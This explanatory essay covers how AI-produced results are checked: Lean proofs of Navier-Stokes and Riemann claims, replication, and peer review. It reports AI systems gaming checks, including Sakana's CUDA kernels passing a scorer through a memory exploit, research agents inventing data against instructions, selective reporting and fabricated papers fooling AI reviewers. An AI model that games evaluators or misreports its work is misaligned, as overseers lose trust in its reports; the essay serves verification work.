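On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of blowup for the Navier-Stokes equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model translated it into Lean in 17 more. The proof uses an external force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof unambiguously settles the problem as the Clay Institute posed it, under statement C.

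Most specialists had been working on the problem without a force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that OpenAI had settled the Clay Institute's version but that the more important question, without a force, remains open. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case, because the blowup disappears without the force. Diego Córdoba, who had developed much of the method with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defended using a force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to one. But Howlett reports that the force in OpenAI's proof is unlike anything that could occur in nature.

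Howlett says the model exploited a loophole in the question. That describes the outcome fairly, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been openly pursuing blowup with a force for years, and Fefferman, who wrote the problem, said he was thrilled that it was solved. This is also not a case of misformalization, since a Lean statement could match C exactly and still leave Silvestre's question open, because C itself differs from what most specialists wanted to know.

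Somebody must also compare the Lean statement with C. Quanta Magazine explains that people still have to do this for any formal proof, but does not say who did it for OpenAI's. Expert opinion since then has been favourable. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician and one of the claim's more prominent critics, also thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But these reported judgements are weaker evidence than a published, definition-by-definition comparison of the two statements.

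### A proved theorem with an unchecked paper

Hansen's criticism concerns the 166-page paper that OpenAI published with the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared that paper with the code and found that in places they prove different things by different arguments. Lean had therefore checked a proof of the theorem, but not the one in the paper.

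A small example from their article shows how this can happen. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The three researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a deliberately bad proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct roots, which give p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, as it should have, but the original argument was still wrong.

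One mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds a function φ, found by solving a simpler equation, in terms of the function F that determines it. To control the first m derivatives of φ, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. The extra derivative arises because the paper sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, where k ranges over pairs of whole numbers, while the Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like a fourth power. The Lean version of another bound, on the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow, contains an extra quantity and does not imply the paper's bound.

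Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that anything in the paper is false. The Lean proof may need only the weaker bounds, and the stronger ones may also be true. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch. According to the Hindustan Times article, the company said its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

That is a reasonable explanation of how the mismatch arose, and if the Lean statement is right, the theorem stands. But someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in their own work can rely only on the Lean version, with five extra derivatives. If they need the bound with four, they have to check the paper's argument by hand. In general, a formal proof of a main theorem supports an intermediate result only if the formal proof also contains that result in the same form.

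Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and a faithful translation has to resolve them. By their measure, resolving them all is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which is already impossible for any algorithm. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart, as they did themselves.

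### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

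Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean rather than a conventional paper, so there was no prose proof that could conflict with the Lean code. But the project was too large for anyone to read, so people had to base their confidence in it on the checkers and the statement.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had verified it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes them certifying that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. Several kernels accepted the exported proof, including two that their developers have proved, relative to set theory, cannot accept a false proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs, but this overlooks the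 possibility that the formal statement itself was wrong, which no checker would have detected.

Here the statement is unusually trustworthy, because Alpöge didn't write it. He proved a proposition that was already in Mathlib under the name "RiemannHypothesis". Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, as part of a project that also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. By August 2026 the American Institute of Mathematics was using the same definition in a list of open problems. In words, the definition is:

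for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The statement has the condition s ≠ 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1. A Lean function must have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns one there, and the condition excludes that point.

The reader must still confirm that "ζ" means the zeta function. Few people would recognise Mathlib's technical definition, but Mathlib also contains proofs of two simpler facts about the function. It equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and it has a derivative at every point except s = 1. Only one function has both properties away from s = 1, so anyone who accepts the two theorems can be sure of the definition there without understanding how it works.

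Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and published a log of his checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he confirmed the target was Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether he could derive statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test of the formal statement, because an accidentally weakened version would probably not imply them. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some of his checks were still running when he updated the log on 22 November, including a second pass of the whole exported proof through Lean's official kernel. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

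The library also proves a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Mathematicians have proposed similar hypotheses for much wider families, which this proof does not cover, so a headline about "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" could easily overstate the result. On 22 November the Clay Institute's website still listed the original problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not a sign of doubt about the proof.

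Alpöge announced a second result on the same day, in which he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. The certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities covers only the Riemann hypothesis and should not be taken as evidence for the Navier–Stokes result, which remains an unverified claim until specialists have examined its statement and proof.

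### Bugs in verified software

Programmers use proof assistants to show that software meets a specification, a formal description of what the software should do. The proof can be correct even when the specification, or the model of the computer it relies on, leaves something out.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers used Rocq to prove that the machine instructions it generates do the same thing as the original program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah gave randomly generated programs to CompCert and several ordinary compilers. They found errors in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to run faster, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. The proof covered those stages of CompCert.

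However, they did find errors elsewhere. For some programs, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. A signed 16-bit number can only run from −32,768 to 32,767, but the developers' formal model of the processor set no such limit, so the instruction was correct in the model. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction because it was impossible on a real computer.

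The proof was valid, and the Utah results are good evidence that it prevented many bugs. But as with "n − 1 = n", the formal numbers behaved differently from the ones people had in mind. Random tests found the error because they ran the compiler's output through real tools instead of the model.

### Reviewing a statement

The best time to review a formal statement is before anyone searches for a proof, when nobody has a result to defend and no search has found a weakness in the statement. In December 2025, a participant in the Lean Zulip (2025) forum urged others to think about how to specify target theorems, so that they could tell whether anyone, human or AI, had proved them. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis served this purpose. If no such definition exists, specialists in the subject should write one, and somebody who knows Lean well should check it for traps such as truncated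 subtraction. A tool like Comparator can later confirm that the submitted theorem matches the specialists' statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses the intended claim.

The reviewers also need to trace every name in the statement to definitions they trust. For definitions from a standard library, this usually means reading a few theorems about each one, as with the zeta function. Definitions that come with the proof need much closer reading. Lean may also treat a mistyped type name as a new variable and accept the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off the setting that allows this, so that Lean reports the mistake.

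Some faults show up only when somebody tries to use the statement. A problem in ProverBench asks for the general solution, in whole numbers, of

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy.

The problem gives the answer as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. In the Lean version, x, y and u are integers, n is a natural number, and the theorem is that whenever x and y satisfy the first equation, the second one holds.

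The first test is to try to prove the opposite, which here takes one line. Let x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0. The first equation holds, because 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, but the second becomes 0 = 1, so the Lean statement is false. Nothing in it connects u with y − 2x, and it covers every n when it should only require that some n exists.

If the author repairs both mistakes, the next test is to try a known solution, such as x = 1 and y = 4, for which both sides of the original equation are 16. Here u is 2, so x + u√3 is about 4.46. The formula fails because this is not a power of 2 + √3, whose powers are 1, about 3.73, about 13.93 and so on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced the error to the original problem, which has x and u the wrong way round. The formula should start with u + x√3, which for this solution is exactly 2 + √3.

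Another known solution exposes a further gap. If x = −1 and y = 0, both sides of the original equation are 0, and u is 2. Then u + x√3 is 2 − √3, or about 0.27, which is smaller than any power of 2 + √3 with n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is the power with n = −1. Reversing the signs of x and y gives another solution, whose value is negative, so the formula must also allow a minus sign. A statement that survives all these tests is:

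integers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy exactly when, for some integer n, (y − 2x) + x√3 equals (2 + √3)ⁿ or −(2 + √3)ⁿ.

The word "exactly" matters because a general solution should include every answer and nothing else. A reviewer can also test this by deriving consequences. With n = 2, the power is 7 + 4√3, so x should be 4 and y should be 15, and indeed 16 + 225 − 1 = 240 = 4 × 4 × 15.

Trying to prove a statement's negation catches false statements but not weak or empty ones. To rule out an empty theorem, the reviewer should find at least one example that meets all its conditions. In the CombiBench problem, looking for such an example would have shown that no sequence and value of N met the condition. To check for weakness, the reviewer can briefly run an automatic prover on the statement. A quick, easy proof of a supposedly hard problem is a reason to reread the statement, as Erdős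 Problem 124 showed. A better check is to derive a known equivalent of the intended claim from the formal statement, because a weaker statement usually won't imply it.

Language models can help people decide which statements to read first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 92 problems and asked about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. The models were much better at spotting a mismatched definition than at judging whether the Lean version preserved the mathematical meaning. A model's warning is worth checking, but an expert still needs to read the statements it passes if anything important depends on them.

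## Rerunning, reproducing and replicating a result

Most research results, such as a finding that a program runs faster or a drug works, depend on measurements rather than proofs. The usual way to check such a result is to do the work again. This can mean three things, depending on how much of the original work the checker reuses.

| | Data | Code | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Original | Original | Numbers the code never produced and, with new random seeds, a lucky run |
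| Reproduction | Usually original | New, written from the description | Errors in the original code, steps missing from the description |
| Replication | New | Original or new | Leaked test data, selective reporting, effects peculiar to the first data |

Not everyone uses the words this way. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability in 2020. It helps to ask what a team changed when it "reproduced" a result.

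### What each kind of repetition catches

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested a system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. They gave it a short program that predicts film ratings, a single data set and two ideas for saving energy, and the system added ten more. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers.

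One experiment concerned cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts. The program splits the data into several parts, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the part left out, then repeats this for each part. The AI Scientist was supposed to try two, three, four and five parts to see how much computing it could save. Its code used two parts every time and never reran the standard method for comparison. The results made the energy-saving method look more accurate than the standard one. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because the method's design allows it to save energy but not to predict better.

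Because the fault was in the code, a rerun would have given the same results, and so would a replication that used the old code on new film ratings. A reproduction would probably have exposed the fault, because a programmer working from the description would have written code that actually varied the number of parts.

A rerun is better at exposing invented numbers. If a paper gives an accuracy of 91% and its code gives 74%, the 91% came from somewhere else. A rerun can also expose luck if it changes the seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% over many seeds, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten seeds will typically give about 81.5%. A rerun with that seed will give 81.5% again, while ten new seeds will average about 80%.

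Reruns are often impossible because researchers don't release the necessary materials. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run. Language models hosted by a company add another problem, because the company can change or withdraw them. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models and had released materials. Only five were fit to repeat. Two of those five were partly reproduced, and none fully.

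If a reproduction disagrees with the original, either program may be wrong, or the description may have left out something important. If it agrees, the checker should confirm that the code is actually new. For instance, Brenner and colleagues asked a coding agent to reproduce the 2012 solar results, and it found the original code online and ran it.

Replication is the only one of the three that can expose leaked test data. If a model has seen the test answers in training, it will score well on that test even if someone else repeats it with new code. It should do worse on questions written after training ended. New tests can expose other kinds of gaming too. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a model the company was training gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard.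 Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The developers suspected gaming, and soon found and fixed the flaw responsible.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the AI Scientist, announced a system that speeds up kernels, the programs used to run neural networks on graphics processors. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing these kernels, which are unrelated to the kernels that check proofs. The system starts with an operation from PyTorch, a widely used software library, and has language models write a kernel that does the same job. It then runs an evolutionary search, in which the models are given up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose new ones.

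Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested the system on 250 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. On 186 of them its best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. The largest gains they claimed on the project's web page attracted more attention, with speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices. They also released more than 17,000 "verified" kernels, so that anyone with a suitable processor could try them.

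Outsiders checked Sakana's claim at once. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025) reports that one user found the system made training three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code. He added that Sakana should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

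*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes most of the statement that Sakana then issued. The system had found a memory exploit in the scoring code that in a number of cases "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness", as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. "Verified" had therefore meant only that a kernel passed a flawed check. The company apologised, said that it had made the scoring code more robust, and promised to revise its paper.

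The statement doesn't explain the memory exploit, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common one. The scoring program calculates the right answer with PyTorch and then reads the kernel's answer from the same region of memory. A kernel that does nothing leaves the right answer in place, so it seems correct and extremely fast. A scorer can prevent this by filling the memory with meaningless values before each test.

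Sakana had some warning. Halfacree reports that the company had already thrown out some results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Six days before the announcement, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which described using quality filters to remove 45 tasks from the same benchmark. It is reasonable to expect more flaws in an evaluator once a search has found one.

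A simple calculation can also rule out some claims without running any code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion of these operations per second, so a kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds hasn't done the full multiplication.

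The corrected gains were much smaller. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer “cheated”* quotes a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha puts the likely improvement at 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports a new run on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times over all 200, but 1.49 times without the tasks that a kernel could exploit. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. The 1.49 is an average from a new experiment with newer language models, so it neither confirms nor corrects the original median of 1.52. That median may not have been far wrong, because a minority of very large false gains barely affects a median.

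Other researchers still use the released kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel and had a reviewing program classify it. If the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest. They used Sakana's own speed figures instead of running the kernels, so their filter could remove gaming visible in the code but could not correct a bad measurement.

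### A flaw that survives every repetition

A false result can pass a rerun, a reproduction and a replication if all of them use the same flawed evaluator. One of the benchmark faults that METR found is a simple example. Softmax is an operation that turns a list of n numbers into positive fractions:

s_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_n)).

Softmax turns n numbers into n fractions that add up to 1, so the mean of the fractions is always 1/n. If a task asks for the mean of the softmax of 1,000 numbers, the answer is always 0.001. A program that ignores its input and returns 0.001 will pass and run very fast.

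Somebody can rerun that program and get the same speed. Another programmer can write a new one from the description "return 1/n" and also get the same speed. A third can test it on fresh random numbers and still get the right answer. The claim that someone has found a fast way to calculate softmax would still be false. The fault is in the task, which should require an output that depends on the input.

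Using Sakana's scoring code on new inputs would have kept the flaw that let a kernel from the CUDA Engineer avoid the correctness check. The number of successful repetitions matters less than whether any of them used a different evaluator.

### How often AI research systems report false results

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that a coding agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data, instead of a real experiment, in eight of ten tasks. This is the source of the most quoted figure, that coding agents invent or invalidate their results 80% of the time. The benchmark has 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops, but they ran the experimental stage on only ten, which they chose as suitable, and used one agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With so few tasks, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

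The ten cases are more informative about the cause. The agent tended to invent data after its code crashed or a piece of software was missing, and it still did so when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers made no sense. One noticed that random guessing had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. A language model that could also read the code caught more cases.

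*EviBound* (2025) describes a smaller test. An agent with only written instructions to keep it honest claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but a program that looked for a finished run and the required files could verify none of them. When the same agent had to pass checks before and after each run, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the eighth before it started. Missing files do not prove that a claim is false, and eight tasks chosen to demonstrate a new framework are weak evidence about agents in general.

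Some systems rarely invent results. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) examines 128 failed experiments by an agent that tests hypotheses on existing data, and finds one invented result. The most common fault, in 36% of the failures, was misreading a p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. A language model classified the failures by type, and people who checked 30 of them agreed with 93% of its labels. Because the agent already had data, it may have had less reason to invent any than an agent whose experiments kept crashing.

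Results from 2026 suggest that newer agents still have the problem, though perhaps in a different form. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed an audit by a language model. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A rerun would reproduce these numbers, so the checker also has to confirm that each one measures what the paper claims.

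The pass rate is uncertain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model audit 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many as the first auditor. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2026 benchmark, SciIntegrity-Bench, in which 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed output. Each task in that benchmark centers on a dilemma about research integrity, so the rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

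Agents also report selectively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection, although every number in such a report can be genuine.

### Choosing the best of twenty

If a team tests 20 worthless methods at the 5% level and reports only its winner, the chance that it will have a false positive to report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

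Somebody then tests the winner once on new data. These data played no part in choosing it, so a worthless winner again has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that such a search produces a false winner that also passes the second test is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%.

This works only if the team tests only the winner on the new data. If it tries all 20 methods again and reports the best, the chance of a false success goes back up to 64%. The chance also rises if the team tests another candidate after each failure. With five worthless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

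A second test also helps when some of the methods work. Suppose that one of the 20 works and that each test detects a real effect 80% of the time. The first round will produce on average 0.8 true passes and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones, so more than half of the apparent successes will be false. After a fresh test of every method that passed, the averages fall to 0.64 true passes and about 0.05 false ones, so only about 7% of the remaining successes will be false. However, the chance that the working method fails at least one test rises from 20% to 36%.

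These figures apply only to methods that pass by luck, not to ones that game the scoring code.

### What a failed replication means

Psychologists have argued about this since 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. The group repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, using the original materials where possible and consulting the original researchers about the design. Of the 97 studies that originally reported a statistically significant effect, 35 did so again when repeated. On average, the new effects were about half the size of the old ones.

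Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) objected that some of the replications differed too much from the original studies to count as replications. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They argued that such differences, together with chance, could account for the failures to replicate. The replicators answered that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about reproducibility and did not yet justify either.

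Part of the dispute is about statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. The replications had an average power of 92%, so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if the published effect sizes were accurate. But published effect sizes are often too large, because journals favour striking results. A test with 92% power to detect the published effect has only about 39% power to detect an effect half that size. The 36% success rate could therefore mean that most of the original effects did not exist, or that nearly all existed but were exaggerated.

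The same calculation shows how much one failure should count. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true before a replication fails, and a false claim fails to replicate 95% of the time. If the replication had 92% power, a true claim would fail 8% of the time, and the reader's confidence should drop to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.95), or about 8%. With 39% power, it should drop only to about 39%. A checker should therefore plan to collect enough data to detect an effect well below the reported one. Detecting an effect half as large with the same power takes about four times as much data. Collecting that much may be impossible in a study of people, but a computer program often only needs to run longer.

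### How to run an independent test

Someone other than the producer of a result should set data aside before the search begins and store it where neither the researchers nor their AI system can read it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of its evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve, advises fixing the random seeds during a search and then testing the winners on held-out data. Fixed seeds make candidates easier to compare, but they also let the search adapt to those particular numbers, so the final test needs new seeds. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes an experiment that measured gaming by hiding one set of tasks from the agents and using it to check whether improvements on the visible score were real.

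The held-back data must also differ from the rest in the ways that matter. If a hospital has several scans of each patient and divides the scans at random, the same patients will appear in both sets, and a model that has learned to recognise them will look better than it is. Data collected after the search has finished is safer.

The checker should then write new scoring code from the claim, without copying the original. For a GPU kernel, this means a new timing method, separate memory for the correct answer, and inputs of several sizes. Lange and colleagues point out that the original benchmark tested each kernel on a single input configuration. Their replacement uses several and measures speed in more than one way. Before testing the kernel, the checker should confirm that the new scorer rejects a program that does nothing and accepts one known to be correct.

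The checker also has to decide beforehand what will count as success. For a kernel claimed to be 50 times faster, the criterion might be a median speed-up of at least 40 times over 100 runs at each of five input sizes, with every answer within a stated error. Without such a criterion, the checker could count a kernel that is only 1.2 times faster as a confirmation.

The final report should include every run, even crashes and seeds with poor results, and give the reason for leaving any out of the average. It should also give the number of candidates the producer tried before choosing this one. The checker can't find that number by rerunning the chosen candidate, so they have to get it from the producer or the logs.

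## Peer review by people and by language models

Few results get an independent test of that kind. Most get only peer review, in which a journal or conference sends the manuscript to specialists, usually unpaid, who recommend whether to publish it. Language models now write many of these reviews. Both human and model reviewers are normally given only the manuscript.

### What a manuscript can reveal

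A well-chosen reviewer can judge whether the argument is coherent, the method could answer the question, and the result is new and fits what is already known. This sometimes exposes a false result, as when an AI agent's invented data gave random guessing too high a score. Novelty is harder to judge because it depends on knowing the literature. The A-Lab's paper passed review at *Nature* before other chemists argued that none of its compounds was new.

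The reviewer has to trust that the researchers did what they describe, that the numbers came from those experiments and that nobody left out the failures. A manuscript about an invented experiment could match one about a real experiment word for word, and then careful reading would not tell them apart.

Reviewers also miss faults that they could have found. Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, yet researchers at Columbia University found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't. The rate in 2023 was one in 2,828, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In 2026, reviewers for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, caught many invented references, but ACL's final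 checks still found them in more than 100 accepted papers. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe counted more than 100 such papers at another conference in the field in 2025. An invented reference suggests that nobody checked that part of the manuscript, though it doesn't make the paper's result false.

### How many errors reviewers find

Researchers can measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting some in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) describes a trial at the medical journal *BMJ* in which about 600 reviewers received papers that each contained nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some of them then took a short training course, which made little difference.

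If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each major error, independently of the others, three reviewers together would find about 64% of them. The real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than the rest. Over 60% of them spotted that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers.

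Human reviewers can miss even a conclusion that doesn't follow from a paper's results. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent a paper about an invented drug trial to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal, and 68% of those who replied did not realise that the results didn't support the conclusions. Language models may be no better. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted flaws in the reasoning that connects papers' results to their claims. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews from a range of automatic systems.

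### Why rewarding acceptance selects for looking sound

When a reviewer asks for an extra experiment, running it might take a month and could undermine the paper's result. An author could instead invent the experiment in a few minutes, and it would look the same on the page. An author can also satisfy many objections by changing the wording. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which rewriting papers without changing their content altered the scores AI reviewers gave them.

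Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to another journal. If each journal has a 20% chance of accepting an unsound paper, an author who tries up to five journals has about a 67% chance of publishing it. The chance rises if the author uses each set of reviews to remove whatever looked suspicious. An AI system can repeat this cycle far more often. Sakana's AI Scientist, for example, includes a simulated reviewer that scores its papers, so a user could generate hundreds and submit only the one that scores highest. As with any evaluator used to select results, the top-scoring paper may be one that exploits the reviewer's errors.

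Reviewers may respond to the flood of papers by checking less, which gives authors more to gain from such papers. Liu and colleagues published a mathematical model of this in November 2026. In the model, authors choose between safe work designed to win acceptance and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and a quick judgement based on surface signs of quality.

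In their worked example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Safe work costs 0.1 to produce and exploratory work costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of safe papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and quick reviewers do the reverse. If a share y of reviews is quick, the author's expected gain from choosing safe work is

0.1 + (1 − y)(0.45 − 0.65) + y(0.65 − 0.45) = −0.1 + 0.4y.

This is positive once y exceeds a quarter, so authors start to switch to safe work while most reviews are still careful. More safe papers mean more work for reviewers, and in the example quick reviewing becomes the better choice for reviewers once over half of authors do safe work. The community therefore ends up in one of two stable states. Either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors play safe and reviewers skim.

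The acceptance rate is 65% in both states, so publication counts would show no difference. But if a safe paper has only 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. The bad state is also hard to leave. When every volunteer reviewer skims, safe work remains the better choice for authors unless someone else carefully reviews more than three quarters of submissions.

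Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to any conference. The model shows how a community could get stuck without anyone cheating, but not whether this has happened.

### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would accept papers about experiments that never took place. They had GPT-5 think up topics in AI research, invent results, graph them and write complete papers. Each paper misled the reader in one of five ways or in all five. GPT-5 never saw any reviews and the papers contained no hidden instructions, so the papers had to succeed on presentation alone.

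Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, each gave every paper an overall score, and the researchers averaged the scores. To decide what average should count as acceptance, they ran the same models on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews and decisions public. ICLR had accepted 31.73% of its submissions, and a threshold of 7 came closest to reproducing that rate. The researchers also set a more lenient threshold of 6.667. Real papers that scored at least this much had about an even chance or better of acceptance at ICLR.

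| How the fabricated papers misled | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one model raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a subtle gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
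| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Each model gave a whole-number score, so a paper needed a total of 21 points to pass the stricter threshold and 20 to pass the lenient one. A difference of one point from one model therefore separates an acceptance rate of 67.0% from one of 82.0%. The comparison with real papers is more informative than either rate. At the threshold where the models accepted roughly a third of real submissions, they accepted two thirds of the fabricated papers that exaggerated their improvements.

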